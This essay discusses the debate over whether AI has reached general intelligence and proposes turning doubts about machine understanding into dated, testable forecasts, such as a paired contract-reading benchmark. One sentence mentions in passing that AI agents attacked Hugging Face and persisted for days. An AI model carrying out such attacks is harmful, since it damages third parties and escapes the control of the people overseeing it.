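*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes a group whose starting definition of general intelligence is "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to a summary by Johnson, of the University of California San Diego, they do not require such a system to be perfect, work like a brain or exceed human ability. They describe three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation and literacy, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary discovery. They think the leading models have reached the first two, and point out that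 few people reach the third.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objected that we know how language models work but not how human minds do. He argued that token prediction fully explains a model's behaviour, so we do not need to add intelligence to the explanation. He would accept that a machine was intelligent only if its known mechanism could not explain what it did.

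This standard seems impossible to meet, because every working machine does what its mechanism makes it do. Drew McDermott's point about Deep Blue applies here, since any explanation of intelligence has to mention parts that are not intelligent. Vannacci also says less about the mechanism than he suggests, because, as Beckmann and Queloz point out, we can infer little from a training objective about how a model meets it. Vannacci's letter implies no forecast, since he and Chen could agree about every future test score and still disagree about intelligence.

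Several philosophers who commented on Daily Nous made similar objections. Tim Maudlin wrote that a large enough look-up table could handle any typed conversation without being intelligent, a point Block made in 1981. Daniel Story noted that the definition covers nearly everything people can do mentally, but that Chen and colleagues exclude control of the body when critics say that models have no body. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, argues that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and that the question itself is a bigger problem than their answer.

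Maudlin also argued that we can reasonably require more evidence of intelligence from a computer than from a person. In a grocery store, we can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if we learned that people had been making convincing fakes. This point does matter to forecasts, because the same caution applies to capability. We know that a person who passes a law exam can usually do many related things. We know much less about what usually goes with a high score in a machine, so we have to test more of those things directly.

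Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, rejects the word "intelligent" for models but denies that this makes them useless. He prefers to describe what machines do, task by task. Because code either runs or doesn't, he thinks a program that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. This is close to the irrelevance view, but he departs from it when he writes that models "do not understand a problem and cannot offer advice". If "advice" requires a mind, this is another claim about words. If it means that people who follow a model's suggestions will do no better than people who don't, a trial could test it.

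Gary Marcus disagreed about both words and predictions. With Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, he wrote *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a short reply in *Nature* that also has a longer version. They argue that Chen and colleagues have weakened the meaning of general intelligence, which they say used to require reliable performance in new situations, not just high scores on known tests. A historian could check this claim about the term, but it isn't evidence of what the models can do.

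Their other claims are testable. They say that models are brittle, sensitive to prompt wording, bad at long tasks, and dependent on people to set up and correct their work. They cite a medical study in which models kept answering correctly after researchers removed key inputs, but their answers became unstable when the questions changed slightly. In another study, models confidently rated the reliability of news sources when the evidence was thin, while people more often withheld judgement. These results suggest specific failures to look for in newer models.

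Some of the testable claims already look too strong, though the one about brittleness has held up better. Marcus and his colleagues wrote that models lack persistent goals and struggle with long reasoning, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July kept working on the same problem for days. Marcus and his colleagues also described the mathematical proofs of the time as rapid recombination of known techniques. That may have been true of those proofs, but mathematicians expect to find new ideas in the later Riemann proof.

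Chen and colleagues make few predictions of their own. They answer the complaint about hallucination by saying that people have false memories too. That is relevant to whether hallucination rules out general intelligence, but it doesn't help predict how often a model will invent a legal case. A law firm that accepted their conclusion would still have to measure that rate.

An older survey also suggests that opinions about understanding don't determine opinions about capability. In mid-2022, before ChatGPT, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 researchers in natural language processing. Fifty-one per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, but only 17 per cent agreed that larger versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. The researchers had guessed that 47 per cent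 of their colleagues would agree with the second claim.

Even if everyone who accepted the claim about scaling also accepted the one about understanding, about two-thirds of those who thought a text-only model could understand language did not accept that scaling would be enough. The two beliefs may still be correlated. The claim about scaling was also extremely strong, so many who rejected it may still have expected rapid progress.

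### What forecasters use instead

Forecasters who set aside the question of whether machines have minds still have to choose what evidence to use. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) compares two methods. One is to extend trends in what AI can already do, as METR does with the length of tasks. The other is to estimate how hard a task is from the computing power, data and feedback a machine would need to learn it.

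Ege Erdil thinks trends are good for forecasting progress on tasks that machines can already do to some extent, but bad for tasks they can't do at all. In a 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for whatever a computer did, and concluded that computers would do best where success was easy to define. Machine learning made the assumption false. Clear criteria still help, but now because developers can use them to check a model's attempts and reward the successful ones. Later in the decade, some economists described AI as a cheap source of predictions, because the systems of the time were good at prediction. Erdil also reprints a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics.

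Erdil makes the same criticism of an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which Marcus and his colleagues use as evidence against general intelligence. Acemoglu expected AI to raise productivity by about 0.7 per cent over ten years. Erdil gives a rough version of the calculation. Language models could affect about 20 per cent of work, and automation would pay for itself in 23 per cent of that, or 4.6 per cent of all work. That work would become about 17.6 per cent more productive, which raises total productivity by about 0.8 per cent. If AI could affect 60 per cent of work and automation paid for itself in half of it, the same method would give over 5 per cent. The low figure depends on the assumption that AI won't learn to do many new things, so it can't be used as evidence for that assumption.

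Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which shows that a physical system can do anything people do. By a common estimate, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over the roughly billion seconds a person lives by age 30. The largest AI training runs had passed this figure about two years before he wrote. Data is available for most tasks, so he concludes that the missing piece is a learning method as good as the brain's.

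Erdil then estimates the chance of finding one. Physical limits imply that evolution used less than 10⁴⁵ operations to find the brain's method, and AI developers may have used up to 10³⁰ so far. He assumes the amount developers need is equally likely to fall within any of the fifteen powers of ten between these figures. If their total rises a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover three of the fifteen, which gives a 20 per cent chance. He halves this to allow for mistakes in the model, then says the real chance should be significantly higher than 10 per cent, because developers can make up for a worse method with more computing power.

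The calculation is clear enough to criticize. The figure of 10⁴⁵ is only an upper limit, and if the true maximum were 10³⁶, the same reasoning would give 50 per cent instead of 20. Erdil's examples of failed extrapolation are also all cases in which people expected too little. He could have found others in which they expected too much, such as Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists.

Erdil predicted that a job's need for scientific skills would make it easier to automate, because evolution has had far longer to improve our seeing and moving than our scientific reasoning. Other researchers had treated that need as a reason to expect the job to resist automation by language models. Erdil's prediction has done well so far. Since March 2025, models have gone from failing olympiad proofs to producing new mathematics, while METR has found much shorter time horizons for making coffee than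 for writing software. Mathematics is only one science, though, and it is unusually easy to check by computer.

Professional forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. It happened in July 2025. Across that question and three others about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10 per cent, and the experts about 25 per cent. The four questions cover the same few years of progress and are not independent, so the results don't show that experts will always be closer. Both groups could have been too cautious without holding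 a mistaken theory of mind.

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, by contrast overestimated how fast AI would progress in 2025. It extended trends such as METR's and assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. It predicted that AI agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by the middle of 2025, but the best published scores that August were about 75 per cent. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted.

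A forecast that doesn't depend on whether machines have minds can still be wrong, but the size of its error is easier to measure. Kokotajlo and Lifland could say how far their predictions had run ahead of events because they had written down scores and dates. Nobody could measure the error in the claim that a model will never really understand programming.

### Turning a doubt about contracts into a forecast

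Suppose a lawyer says that a language model "does not really understand contracts." She probably expects it to make mistakes that a competent lawyer wouldn't, and we can ask her which ones. She may also be making a point about minds, but that point gives us nothing to forecast.

She might answer that the model recognizes familiar clauses but doesn't work out how they affect each other. We can turn that into a task in which the model has to read a sales contract and a short account of what happened, then identify who owes what and which clauses decide it. For example, clause 3 lets customers return goods within 30 days for a full refund, but clause 14 excludes goods made to the customer's own design. If a customer returns custom-built shelves after 12 days, the seller owes no refund.

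The altered cases should show whether the model is reading the contract or relying on what contracts usually contain. Lawyers write 200 new contracts and keep them private. For each, they write a second version in which one changed clause reverses the answer. For example, if clause 14 excludes only goods the customer has damaged, the seller has to refund the undamaged shelves. The model gets a point only if it answers both versions correctly. A model that ignores the change will get exactly one answer right in every pair, so it scores zero, whereas it would score 50 per cent if we counted single answers.

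In a third version, the lawyers change the wording but not the answer. They might rename the parties, reorder the clauses or add an irrelevant clause about delivery vans. In a fourth, they remove the information that settles the question, so the right answer is that it can't be determined from the contract. A model that still gives a confident answer is relying on the usual terms of such contracts, like the medical models that answered without the key inputs.

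We then set the threshold and the date. Experienced commercial lawyers take the test first, under the same conditions. If they get about 90 per cent of the pairs right, we can require the model to get 180 of the 200, with at least 180 right answers on each of the other two sets. We also fix in advance that the model will be the best one on public sale on 31 December 2027 and that it gets one attempt at each question. Lawyers who don't know whose answers they are reading will mark them. A model that would get 88 per cent of such pairs right in the long run still has about a one-in-five chance of reaching 180 by luck, so a result close to the threshold should not count for much.

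The lawyer now gives a probability instead of a verdict. Say she puts the chance that the model will pass at 10 per cent, and a colleague puts it at 70. A standard way to score them is to square the difference between each forecast and the result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so that a lower score is better:

| | Lawyer (10%) | Colleague (70%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model passes | 0.81 | 0.09 |
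| The model fails | 0.01 | 0.49 |

If the model passes, the lawyer can still say that it doesn't really understand contracts, and she may be right in Searle's sense. But her forecast will have been wrong, and she can't use the same doubt to predict that the model will misread the next contract of this kind. The test doesn't cover whether the model can negotiate a contract or notice that a client is about to sign a bad one. If she doubts those abilities, she would need a separate forecast for each, with its own task and date.
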